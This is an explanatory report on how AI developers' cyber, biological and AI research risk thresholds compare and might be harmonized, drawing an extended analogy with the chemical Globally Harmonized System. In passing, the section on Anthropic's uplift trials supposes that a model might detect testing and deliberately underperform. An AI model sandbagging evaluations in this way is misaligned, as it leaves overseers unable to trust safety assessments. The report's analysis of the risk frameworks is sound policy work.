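Testers who use different baselines can reach conclusions about the same model that seem to conflict. OpenAI's system card includes two such findings, and both can be true. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared GPT-5.5 with a recent predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, and found only a marginal increase in cyber capabilities. Irregular considered what GPT-5.5 adds to a person's own skill and found that it gave significant help to novices and moderately skilled attackers.

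In this case the choice of baseline did not affect the safeguards, because OpenAI treated all of these models as High. Users could still wrongly take "marginal increase" to mean that GPT-5.5 posed little danger. A company that compared each model only with the one before could also end up with weaker safeguards. If each of ten releases made attackers 10% more effective, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make attackers about 2.6 times as effective (1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6).

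Differences in severity cut-offs have also affected safeguards less than one might expect from their size. Suppose someone used Astra in a single cyberattack that caused $5 billion in property damage. That is five times California's threshold for a catastrophe, so the attack would count as one if it met the law's other conditions, but the damage is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Astra would probably still be in the top cyber tier of both of OpenAI's scales, which share most of their wording.

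The extra work falls mostly on the people who write and read risk assessments. OpenAI has to explain how one model measures up to two definitions of disaster, and a regulator who receives both assessments must work out whether a difference in the grades reflects the model or the definition. The cut-off could change the safeguards for a weaker model that could contribute to a billion-dollar attack but not to a far larger one, because California's definition would cover that danger and OpenAI's older framework might not.

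## Can thresholds on one scale be converted into another?

To convert a threshold from one scale to another, an analyst needs estimates that neither scale contains, and for AI those estimates are still too rough to settle most cases. The companies' industry body has found much shared wording, but this is of limited help. Anterola and colleagues went further and looked for common units: dollars for cyberattacks, casualties for biological weapons, and the speed of progress for AI research.

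### Shared words without a shared unit

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six member companies and finds that they differ only slightly. In general, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

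Nobody has defined "significantly". Some companies write "meaningful" or "material" instead, and the Forum accepts that each developer must use its own judgement. The baselines also differ. Amazon compares a model with whatever is publicly available now, while OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so a conversion between their thresholds that was right in 2025 could be wrong a year later.

The companies' terms for attackers can also mislead. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled" actor is someone with a science or engineering education. A model that helped a biology graduate make a known weapon would probably be High on both scales. But someone who equated "novice" with Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" would expect Microsoft to grade the model Critical.

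The Frontier Model Forum repeated the exercise for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which identifies two common thresholds, one for significant help to attackers with limited skills and one for carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. Again, "significant" has no definition, and the companies have not agreed on what counts as a well-protected target. The Forum published this consensus on 13 February 2026 with Anthropic's cyber wording in its table, and Anthropic dropped the cyber category 11 days later.

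The Forum says no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed either kind of threshold, and the right combination of evidence is still unclear. Two companies could therefore use identically worded thresholds, run different tests and grade the same model differently.

Developers also have no standard numerical definition of severe harm, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges. It gives tens of billions of dollars as an indication of large-scale damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. Some governments do set numerical thresholds. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

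Agreeing on such a number would help only if companies tied their capability thresholds to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked OpenAI down because its capability thresholds have no explicit link to its definition of severe harm.

### From capability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to link the scales. They take their unit from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), who argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds can help a company decide where to set its capability thresholds. The company would first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would cause that much harm.

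The procedure comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues' *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (2025). It has six steps: define scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results. For each type of attack, the central calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

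The analyst does this calculation with and without AI, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up the differences across all types of attack. The analyst then multiplies the total by a number that depends on how the model is released. This number is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less than 1 for access limited to vetted users. It can be more than 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

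Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, is the largest item in the cyber example. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That makes $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the new ones would succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

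This counts only the new attempts. If existing criminals also used the model, and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, phishing would cost another $16 billion.

Across ten types of attack, the added harm under public access is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law. To bring the added harm down to that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to roughly 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access.

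Estimated exposure is the product of four fractions, plus an allowance for leaks. The fractions are how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can still use, how heavily they can use it, and how often they avoid detection. If 10% of attackers get in and the other three fractions are each one half, the product is 1.25%. A leak allowance of 0.2% brings exposure to 1.45%, just under the limit. If 12% of attackers got in, exposure would be 1.7%, over the limit.

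The next table gives their results for three estimates of what cybercrime already costs the world each year.

| Release condition | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion (central estimate) | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
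| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

### What the $67.9 billion rests on

Vetted access looks comfortably safe in this table because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled attackers and 9% for the most skilled. They call these numbers audit targets and say that real figures would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around refusals, and how well the developer protects the weights. Some of that data may not be public.

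The other inputs are also weak. The central estimate of $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. Anterola and colleagues divided this estimate among the ten types of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, so they are not independent evidence. Every dollar figure scales with the total, so the permitted exposure could be from about 0.7% to 7.4% even if all the other assumptions were right.

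Despite this uncertainty, the estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. With the other inputs unchanged, a model that never finished the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, mostly by helping with phishing, email fraud and common malware. Each successful run out of ten adds only $3 billion. The calculation therefore puts a model that fails the test and one that passes it on the same side of the $1 billion line, so it can't show where between them a threshold belongs.

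The test result may not be a good input in any case. Mythos Preview completed the test in six of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use that 60% as the success rate for AI-assisted attacks on company networks. When they instead multiply another study's ransomware figures for the chance of getting through each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

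They also set the benefits for defenders to zero, although a model that finds flaws can help people patch them. This omission matters most for the common attacks, which make up 73% of the total and against which the authors judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. That is still far above $1 billion, but this calculation assumes defenders gain no benefit against the more sophisticated attacks.

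The comparison with California's law is the weakest part of the exercise because the law's $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds and thefts. Only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average: disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale. By the paper's numbers, AI would add one success of either kind about every 380 years, and the two types contribute less than $10 million to the yearly total. Attacks on software suppliers are more worrying. They average $500 million, some could pass $1 billion, and AI would add about one every three years.

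Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use $1 billion only as a rough reference. The 1.5% figure is therefore what a regulator would ask for if it decided to limit the total yearly harm from one model to $1 billion. No legislature, including California's, has set such a limit.

Even a perfect estimate would not be enough to convert OpenAI's "High" to Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks, because Google DeepMind has not put a figure on "severe" harm. The central estimate of harm from public access to Mythos Preview would be 68 times the threshold if "severe" meant $1 billion a year, but would fall below it if "severe" meant hundreds of billions, as in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

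### One completed attack as a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber trigger based on a test result instead of any of these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, from start to finish. Testers would fix the budget at 100 million tokens per attempt, use the same software setup for every model, and announce the number of attempts beforehand. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered safeguards in April 2026, when only OpenAI's policy had a cyber tier.

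This is a shared test, so no thresholds need converting. It also does well on a standard that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets, that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Small disagreements about a model's results don't change the outcome. Anterola and colleagues credit GPT-5.5 with two completions in ten, while its system card reports one and AISI later recorded three, but all three counts meet the trigger.

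However, part of the rule does not work as intended. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero, to stop the outcome from "turning on a single noisy draw". This interval is a standard estimate, based on a limited number of trials, of the range in which the true success rate probably lies. But its lower end is above zero after any success. It is about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts and about 0.025% for one in a hundred. This requirement is therefore equivalent to "at least one success", which a single lucky run can meet.

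One success proves that a model can complete the attack, but this is true even of a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Whether a model triggers the rule depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. A company that wanted to avoid triggering the rule would argue for fewer attempts, so someone else should choose the number.

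To guard against luck, the rule would need a threshold above zero for the lower end of the confidence interval. If the threshold were 5%, for example, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview's first AISI result would have met that standard, but GPT-5.5's first result would not. Anterola and colleagues considered requiring a 5% success rate but rejected it because any particular number is open to dispute, unlike the difference between no successes and some. That is a fair reason to prefer "at least one success", but the confidence interval then adds nothing to the rule.

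Similarly, fixing the budget at 100 million tokens prevents testers from reaching different verdicts because they used different amounts, but attackers can use more. A model that fails every attempt at that budget might succeed at a larger one, and the trigger would miss it.

The trigger also covers only the lowest of several planned levels. Anterola and colleagues want two higher levels, one for finding and exploiting unknown flaws and one for breaking into hardened targets, but they give no passing score for either. Completing The Last Ones would not distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI graded Astra a level higher and Astra solved a harder network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues do not think companies can yet align their thresholds at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent.

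### Why biology has no floor

The three leading companies word their biology thresholds more similarly than their cyber thresholds, at least for the lower ones. But Anterola and colleagues could not turn this similar wording into a minimum threshold, because there is no shared way to measure it.

Even the agreement on wording is fragile. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold, and that "many models already" met the upper one if taken literally. Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold in May, so the version that Anterola and colleagues analysed in July was already out of date.

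The formula for biological attacks is the same as for cyberattacks, with harm counted in casualties. The method divides an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 1% chance of completing everything else, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that perfected the plan would raise that to only 1%. High scores on tests of biological knowledge can therefore exaggerate the danger while the practical stages remain hard.

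The difficulty of those stages is uncertain. An attacker may have several ways to get materials. If each of three independent routes has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. AI may also be making practical work easier. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that help non-experts design gene-editing experiments. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Brent and McKelvey report that current models can guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. None of this work demonstrates a complete attack, but it suggests that the practical barriers will weaken.

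A usable test would need to cover the whole process, leave room for models to improve, and have the confidence of several companies. Anterola and colleagues found none that did all three:

- Written questions about planning an attack no longer distinguish between the best models, because they all score near the top.
- A test of practical virology still has room, with the best models at about 52% and experts at about 22%, but it covers only one stage.
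- Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people write protocols, cover more of the process, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. A model might also detect that it is being tested and give less help than it could.

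In cybersecurity, analysts can eventually use breach reports to identify bad estimates. There is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks, so experts' estimates of how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given stage can't be checked in the same way. Better surveys of experts would make these estimates more consistent but could not show that they were right.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor would look like if the estimates existed. Experts would judge how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers across many scenarios. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results reached, for example, a doubling in the chance of a successful attack. This is a cautious standard, because only one scenario in ten would need to show such an increase. The increase would have to come mainly from help with acquiring materials,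 formulation and delivery, since models already do well at planning. The floor would concern mass-casualty attacks, with far more victims than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition.

### Five times as fast, or twice as fast for longer

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for the least demanding speed threshold that all three companies have in effect accepted, rather than estimating harm. They propose that a model crosses the floor if it makes AI progress run at five times its normal pace for at least three months.

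The figure comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's threshold requires double the normal pace over a year. If "several" means three, the two amount to the same extra progress:

- Five times the pace for three months gives 15 months of normal progress in 3 months, or 12 extra months.
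- Double the pace for a year gives 24 months of normal progress in 12 months, also 12 extra months.

The match depends on taking "several" to mean three months. If it meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require 24 extra months. The match also assumes that both companies have the same normal pace in mind. Google DeepMind's threshold refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, so it is compatible with this floor, but equally compatible with one at three times the normal pace.

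Two thresholds that require the same extra progress can still be reached at different times. The table shows three ways a year could go. It covers only the speed tests and assumes that AI caused the acceleration. The last column uses Anthropic's July 2026 wording and assumes that the fastest pace Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI was 1.5 times normal.

| Pace during the year | Normal progress achieved | Proposed floor | Double the normal pace | Double the fastest earlier pace |
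|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times normal for 3 months, then normal | 24 months | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Twice normal throughout | 24 months | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Four times normal throughout | 48 months | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

In the last row, the company never crosses the floor, even though it makes 36 extra months of progress, three times what the floor is meant to detect. The floor responds to short bursts but can miss a slower acceleration that adds up to much more progress.

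Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview scored 161, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That pace of about 44 points a year is 2.7 times the pace of about 16 between two earlier Claude models. It is well below the floor but above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Mythos Preview did not necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. The baseline pace comes from only two models, and the scores are approximate readings from a chart.

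Anterola and colleagues worked from the April wording of the policy, before Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest earlier pace. If that pace was 1.5 times normal, the new test requires 36 months of progress in a year. A company could then cross the floor without crossing Anthropic's threshold, as in the first row, so the floor would no longer be a minimum that Anthropic had already accepted.

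The floor uses a fixed historical trend, so steady progress never crosses it. Since Anthropic's July clarification, steady progress cannot meet the company's speed test either, which brings the two measures closer on this point.

The index and Anthropic's threshold still differ in whether the cause of faster progress matters. Suppose a company progresses five times as fast because it has bought far more chips. The index would show the acceleration but not its cause, while Anthropic's threshold would not apply. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing has also jumped, but they argue that such rapid progress could justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause, because defences against other AI risks would have less time to adapt.

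An index of past progress also reacts late. A model's score reflects research done before the model was available to help, so any acceleration it causes will appear only in its successors' scores. Anthropic's threshold can apply earlier because it covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. A model could also meet Anthropic's separate replacement test before progress had sped up, and the proposed floor would not register it.

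## How did chemical hazard labels come to share one system?

Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which sets out how to grade chemical hazards and what to print on the label. Each country still decides what else to do about a dangerous chemical. The negotiators had one large advantage over anyone trying to align AI tiers today, because most existing chemical systems already measured acute poisoning in the same unit and disagreed mainly about the cutoffs between grades.

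### One poison under the old rules

The LD50 measures how poisonous a substance is. It is the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of the test animals, so a lower number means a stronger poison. Flinn Scientific, a laboratory supplier, gives the example of aniline, with an LD50 of 250 mg/kg when rats swallow it. A substance with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg is almost as poisonous. If the rats weigh 250 grams each, a dose of about 64 milligrams per rat (257 × 0.25) would kill half of them.

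*A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) cites EU findings from 2006 that the EU classified such a substance as "harmful" and India classified it as "non-toxic". American agencies also disagreed with one another. Sullivan's *The Globally Harmonized System for Classification & Labeling of Chemicals (GHS)* lists the older cut-offs used in the rest of this table.

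| Older system | Range for the grade (mg/kg) | Grade at 257 mg/kg | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | Over 50 to 500 | Toxic | An "appropriate" warning, with no set wording |
| US pesticides | Over 50 to 500 | Category II | "Warning", may be fatal if swallowed |
| US consumer products | Over 50 to 5,000 | Toxic | "Warning" or "Caution", harmful if swallowed |
| US transport | Over 50 to 500 for liquids, or to 200 for solids | Lowest toxic grade if liquid, none if solid | Transport markings, if graded |
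| Canadian workplaces | Over 50 to 500 | Toxic | An appropriate risk phrase |
| European Union | Over 200 to 2,000 | Harmful | Harmful if swallowed |
| India | Not given by Ta and colleagues | Non-toxic | Not given |

The number of levels differed too. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), American workplace rules had two levels of acute toxicity, the European Community had three, and most other systems had three or four. "Toxic" was therefore the lower level under the American rules but the middle level under the European ones.

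Anyone who knew a substance's LD50 could look up its grade in every system, but knowing its grade in one system was not always enough to find its grade in another. A substance that the EU called "harmful" could have an LD50 of 300 or 1,500. Under American workplace rules, a substance with an LD50 of 300 was "toxic", while one with an LD50 of 1,500 had no grade for acute poisoning.

Exporters had to classify and label the same product again for each market. According to *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), some multinational companies estimated that more than 100 different sets of rules on hazard warnings applied to their products. The guide gives the example of ToxiFlam, an imaginary flammable liquid with an LD50 of 275 mg/kg, which needed different labels for workers, shoppers, farmers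 and truck drivers within the United States alone.

### The same substance under the GHS

The GHS has five categories for acute toxicity. The cut-offs below are from a pocket guide by CSUDH, a Californian university, and the wording is from *Assigning hazard categories*, a guide by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement | Symbol |
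|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 2 | Over 5 to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 3 | Over 50 to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 4 | Over 300 to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed | Exclamation mark |
| 5 | Roughly 2,000 to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed | None |

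At 257 mg/kg, the substance is in Category 3. Its label has a skull and crossbones and the words "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed", whether it is a solid or a liquid, and no matter who will use it.

UNECE (2009), the UN commission that publishes the system, describes Category 5 as a way to identify chemicals of fairly low toxicity that could still endanger vulnerable people. An assessor can place a chemical there using evidence other than the LD50, such as signs of poisoning in humans.

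### From an American rule to a UN book

OSHA called for international agreement in 1983, in the preamble to its first rule on chemical hazard warnings. As quoted in the timeline *History of GHS*, the agency argued that shared standards would help people recognise hazards, avoid "technical barriers to trade" and spare companies from giving the same information twice.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, took up the idea six years later. The ILO's *Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001), a late draft of the labelling rules, traces the project to a resolution that India presented in June 1989. The resolution called only for an assessment of the size of the task. The ILO adopted a convention on chemical safety at work in 1990, then wrote the assessment and started the project.

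At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments gave the project a mandate and a deadline. They agreed that a harmonized system of classification and labelling, with data sheets and easily understood symbols, "should be available, if feasible, by the year 2000".

No single organisation had the expertise to do all of this, so a coordinating group divided the work:

- The UN's experts on the transport of dangerous goods led on physical hazards, such as explosion and fire, in cooperation with the ILO.
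- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already wrote guidelines for testing chemicals, took health hazards, environmental hazards and mixtures.
- The ILO took labels and data sheets.

The coordinating group worked by consensus and included governments, industry and workers. OSHA chaired it.

The transport experts had a head start because transport rules for physical hazards and acute toxicity were already largely harmonized, according to the foreword to the United Nations text. OSHA's guide explains that the GHS took many of its physical criteria from those rules. The ILO's working group on labels, by contrast, did not exist until March 1998, less than two years before the target date.

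The negotiators missed the target. The coordinating group held its sixteenth meeting in May 2000, according to the United Nations' *Draft report on the sixteenth consultation* (2000), and the ILO group still had labelling questions to settle in 2001. In its *Bahia Declaration on Chemical Safety*, the international forum IFCS set a later goal of having the system adopted by 2003.

In October 1999, while the system was still being developed, the UN created a permanent sub-committee to look after it. The coordinating group completed its work in 2001, and the sub-committee adopted the GHS in December 2002. The UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003, and the first edition of the official text, which users call the "Purple Book", came out the same year.

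### What the negotiators had to give up

Four systems formed the basis for the GHS: the American rules for workplaces, consumers and pesticides; their Canadian equivalents; the EU's directives; and the UN's transport recommendations. The negotiators also looked at other countries' rules, but these four counted as the "major" systems.

UNITAR, the UN's training institute, sets out the main principles of the negotiations in *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024). The new system would not reduce protection, would cover all types of chemicals, and would classify them by their intrinsic hazards. Everyone with a stake would take part, and ordinary users had to be able to understand the result. Every existing system would also have to change, which presumably made the deal easier to accept because no government had to adopt another's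 rules while the other changed nothing.

The Category 3 upper limit for acute toxicity, 300 mg/kg, falls between the EU's old limit for "toxic" (200) and the American and Canadian workplace limit (500). OSHA, Canada and the EU all had to change their criteria. OSHA and the US pesticide regulator would also have to start requiring hazard symbols, and Canada and the EU would have to replace theirs.

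The negotiators do not seem to have kept the promise about protection for every substance. In the EU, a chemical at 257 mg/kg moves up from "harmful" to "toxic". In American workplaces, a chemical at 1,000 mg/kg that had no acute-toxicity grade could now get one, Category 4, but a chemical at 400 mg/kg moves down from "toxic" to "harmful". Transport rules cover only the more severe categories, up to 300 mg/kg, so a liquid at 400 mg/kg that once counted as toxic cargo in the United States no longer would.

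Moving to GHS can make a single label stronger in some ways and weaker in others. An American pesticide at 257 mg/kg used to carry the words "may be fatal if swallowed" but no symbol. A GHS label would have milder words, a stronger signal word and a skull. The promise makes sense if it applies to a system's protection as a whole, but that reading leaves a lot of room for judgement.

The negotiators also argued about whether labels should describe hazard or risk. Some countries' consumer labels already reflected the likelihood of injury, so a product with a dangerous ingredient might not need a warning if normal use released very little of it. Others held that buyers had a right to know about the hazard regardless. The ILO's working group had "a broad range of opinions" and passed the question to a smaller group.

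The GHS classifies chemicals by hazard, but lets authorities consider the likelihood of harm when deciding what information to give for a particular use. An annex shows how a country could do this for the long-term health effects of consumer products. Two countries can therefore agree on a chemical's hazard and still require different warnings on a household product that contains it.

### Classes, categories and labels

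A hazard class is a kind of hazard, such as acute toxicity, and a hazard category is a grade of severity within it. OSHA's guide describes 16 classes of physical hazard, as well as classes for health hazards, such as cancer and skin damage, and for harm to aquatic life. Category 1 is always the most severe, but the number of categories varies by class. Flammable liquids have four, and chemicals that corrode metal have one.

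Categories in different classes are not equivalent. The ILO group debated how to compare the severity of a long-term effect such as cancer with that of a physical hazard such as fire, and doubted that anyone could compare them directly. It still wanted labels to convey a similar level of concern. The signal words partly achieve this by using "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones in every class.

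The category determines most of the label. Each category has its own hazard statement, usually with a signal word and a pictogram. Except in transport, the pictogram is a black symbol on white in a red diamond. The label also names the product and the supplier and gives precautions, such as wearing gloves. If a chemical has several hazards, the label carries every hazard statement but only the stronger signal word, and a skull and crossbones replaces the exclamation mark. ToxiFlam's GHS label therefore has one "Danger", followed by "Toxic if swallowed" and "Flammable liquid and vapor".

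Workplaces also get a safety data sheet, a longer document with 16 headings in a fixed order, including first aid, firefighting, storage and disposal. The fixed order matters most in an emergency, when someone may need to find the right section of an unfamiliar sheet quickly.

Most products are mixtures, which makes their health and environmental hazards harder to grade. If there are test results for the mixture itself, the assessor normally uses them. If not, the assessor may reason from similar mixtures or, if that fails, calculate the result from the ingredients. Ta and colleagues give an example from the EU's version of the rules, in which a mixture contains 0.8% of a substance that corrodes skin and 5% of one that irritates it. The corrosive substance's percentage is multiplied by ten, so the total is 10 × 0.8% + 5% = 13%. The limit is 10%, so the mixture counts as a skin irritant even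 though neither ingredient would be enough alone.

Companies can do all of this themselves. The GHS has no international authority that classifies chemicals and no official world list, because a list was expected to go out of date. It does not require anyone to test a chemical for health effects, and it accepts results from older tests if they were scientifically sound. These rules saved money and spared animals when countries adopted the system. Without a testing requirement, though, a chemical may lack a hazard category because nobody has studied it, unless another law requires the tests.

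### Building blocks

The GHS is voluntary, and no global body enforces it. It becomes binding when a country writes it into law. Each hazard class and category is a "building block" that a country can adopt or omit, and its choices can differ between workplaces, consumer products, pesticides and transport.

But a country that adopts a block must use the GHS criteria for it. According to Ta and colleagues, it should also adopt the categories in a class in order, starting with the most severe and without skipping any. It may adopt acute toxicity Categories 1 to 4, for example, but not 1, 2 and 4. The ILO draft treats moving a cut-off as "contrary to harmonisation".

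If one country adopts all five acute-toxicity categories and another stops at Category 4, both must still put the 257 mg/kg substance in Category 3. But a substance at 3,000 mg/kg may need a "Warning" label in the first country and none in the second, so countries can still label weak poisons differently.

The negotiators accepted this because different users need different information. An OSHA presentation from 2006 explains that the broad range of acute-toxicity categories was meant to protect children from consumer products, which is not a factory inspector's main concern. Transport rules may leave out signal words and hazard statements because drivers and firefighters rely on symbols they can recognise from a distance. Requiring every regulator to adopt every category would have made the system more uniform, but some might have refused to join.

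### A new edition every two years

The sub-committee revises the GHS every two years. It and its parent committee agreed on changes for the eleventh edition in December 2024 (The Compliance Center, *GHS Update*, 2025), and the UN published that edition in September 2025. CIRS Group, a consultancy, reports that draft amendments for the twelfth edition, from July 2026, would adjust the classification of explosives and the advice on skin contact with chemicals that react with water or ignite in air.

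A new edition changes a country's law only if that country has chosen to update automatically. *Model Legislation for the Implementation of the Globally Harmonized System* (2025), from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, suggests that updating less often, after public consultation, may be more practical than updating automatically, because every revision can mean new guidance, software and training.

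The drawback is that trading partners may use different editions of the GHS. UNITAR's model law includes an optional clause allowing labels based on another edition if they are at least as informative about hazards and safety. Without a clause like this, frequent revisions could bring back some of the duplicate labelling that the GHS was meant to end.

### What the system leaves to each country

The GHS standardizes how people classify chemicals and tell others about their hazards. It does not limit exposure, ban chemicals, or require licences to use them. One country could ban the 257 mg/kg substance from household products while another let anyone buy it, and both could be following the GHS.

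This division goes back to the Rio summit. The summit's plan for chemicals, the United Nations' *Chapter 19*, had six programme areas. Harmonized labelling was one of them, and guidelines for acceptable exposure came under another, on assessing risks.

The GHS does not cover medicines, food additives, cosmetics or pesticide residues in food at the point where people take or use them, but it covers the workers who handle these products earlier. It also normally excludes finished objects such as chairs and plastic toys.

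The boundary is less clear on a safety data sheet, which has a heading for exposure controls. The GHS sets the heading, but each country decides which limits go under it. In 2006, OSHA asked for comments on adopting the system. According to Sullivan, some respondents wanted the sheets to show only OSHA's legal limits, while others wanted to keep a professional body's recommended limits as well, because many of OSHA's were out of date.

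Adopting a shared definition can also unintentionally change what national rules require. Some of OSHA's other safety standards, including the one for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, used the definition of "flammable" from its rule on hazard warnings. If OSHA changed that definition to match the GHS, a plant could come under the stricter standard, or drop out of it, without changing its operations. According to Sullivan, the plan was to align the definition but keep the standard's scope unchanged, and OSHA had to review every standard the change might affect.

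## What did the chemical system cost, and what did it bring?

In *Hazard Communication* (2012), the rule that made the GHS part of US workplace law, OSHA forecast that American employers would spend about $2.1 billion on the switch. With colour ink included and the total spread over 20 years, the cost is $201 million a year, compared with benefits that OSHA valued at $757 million a year. OSHA calculated the costs mostly by multiplying hours by wages. Its benefit estimate rests largely on two assumed percentages, and surveys suggest that many workers who see the labels still misread them.

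### What employers had to pay for

| Item | One-off cost | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training workers | $1,118 million | $95.4 million |
| Managers' time to learn the rules and update their programmes | $692 million | $59.0 million |
| Colour printing | $12 million for printers | $24.1 million, mostly for ink and label stock |
| Reclassifying chemicals and rewriting labels and data sheets | $281 million | $22.5 million |
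| Total | $2.1 billion | $201 million |

The yearly equivalent works like a mortgage payment, with interest at 7%.

Training is the largest cost because so many people needed it. OSHA estimated that 43.8 million workers would spend an average of about 50 minutes learning the new symbols and data sheet layout. Their time would cost $785 million, and the time of the managers teaching them another $333 million. The agency had first allowed half an hour for most workers, then doubled it after employers objected.

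Reclassification was cheap, although it sounds like the hardest part. Companies had about 1.4 million data sheets to check, but they did not need to test anything again. Many had also done the work already, because they exported to countries that used the GHS or because transport rules used the same criteria for physical hazards. OSHA estimated that companies had already paid 53% of the cost of reclassification.

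The red border around each symbol cost more than reclassifying the chemicals. American companies print about 949 million hazard labels a year, and many of them had printed only in black. Colour would cost a small firm with a laser printer an extra 13 or 14 cents per label, and a large firm with industrial printers an extra one or two cents.

A slow transition kept the total cost down. Companies had until June 2015 to change their labels and data sheets, so they could fit most of the work into revisions they would have made anyway. An oil industry group told OSHA that one small refinery had recently spent $200,000 on new signs. OSHA counted almost nothing for signs because firms already replace them every three to five years. It acknowledged that with a two-year deadline, it would have had to count the full price of replacements.

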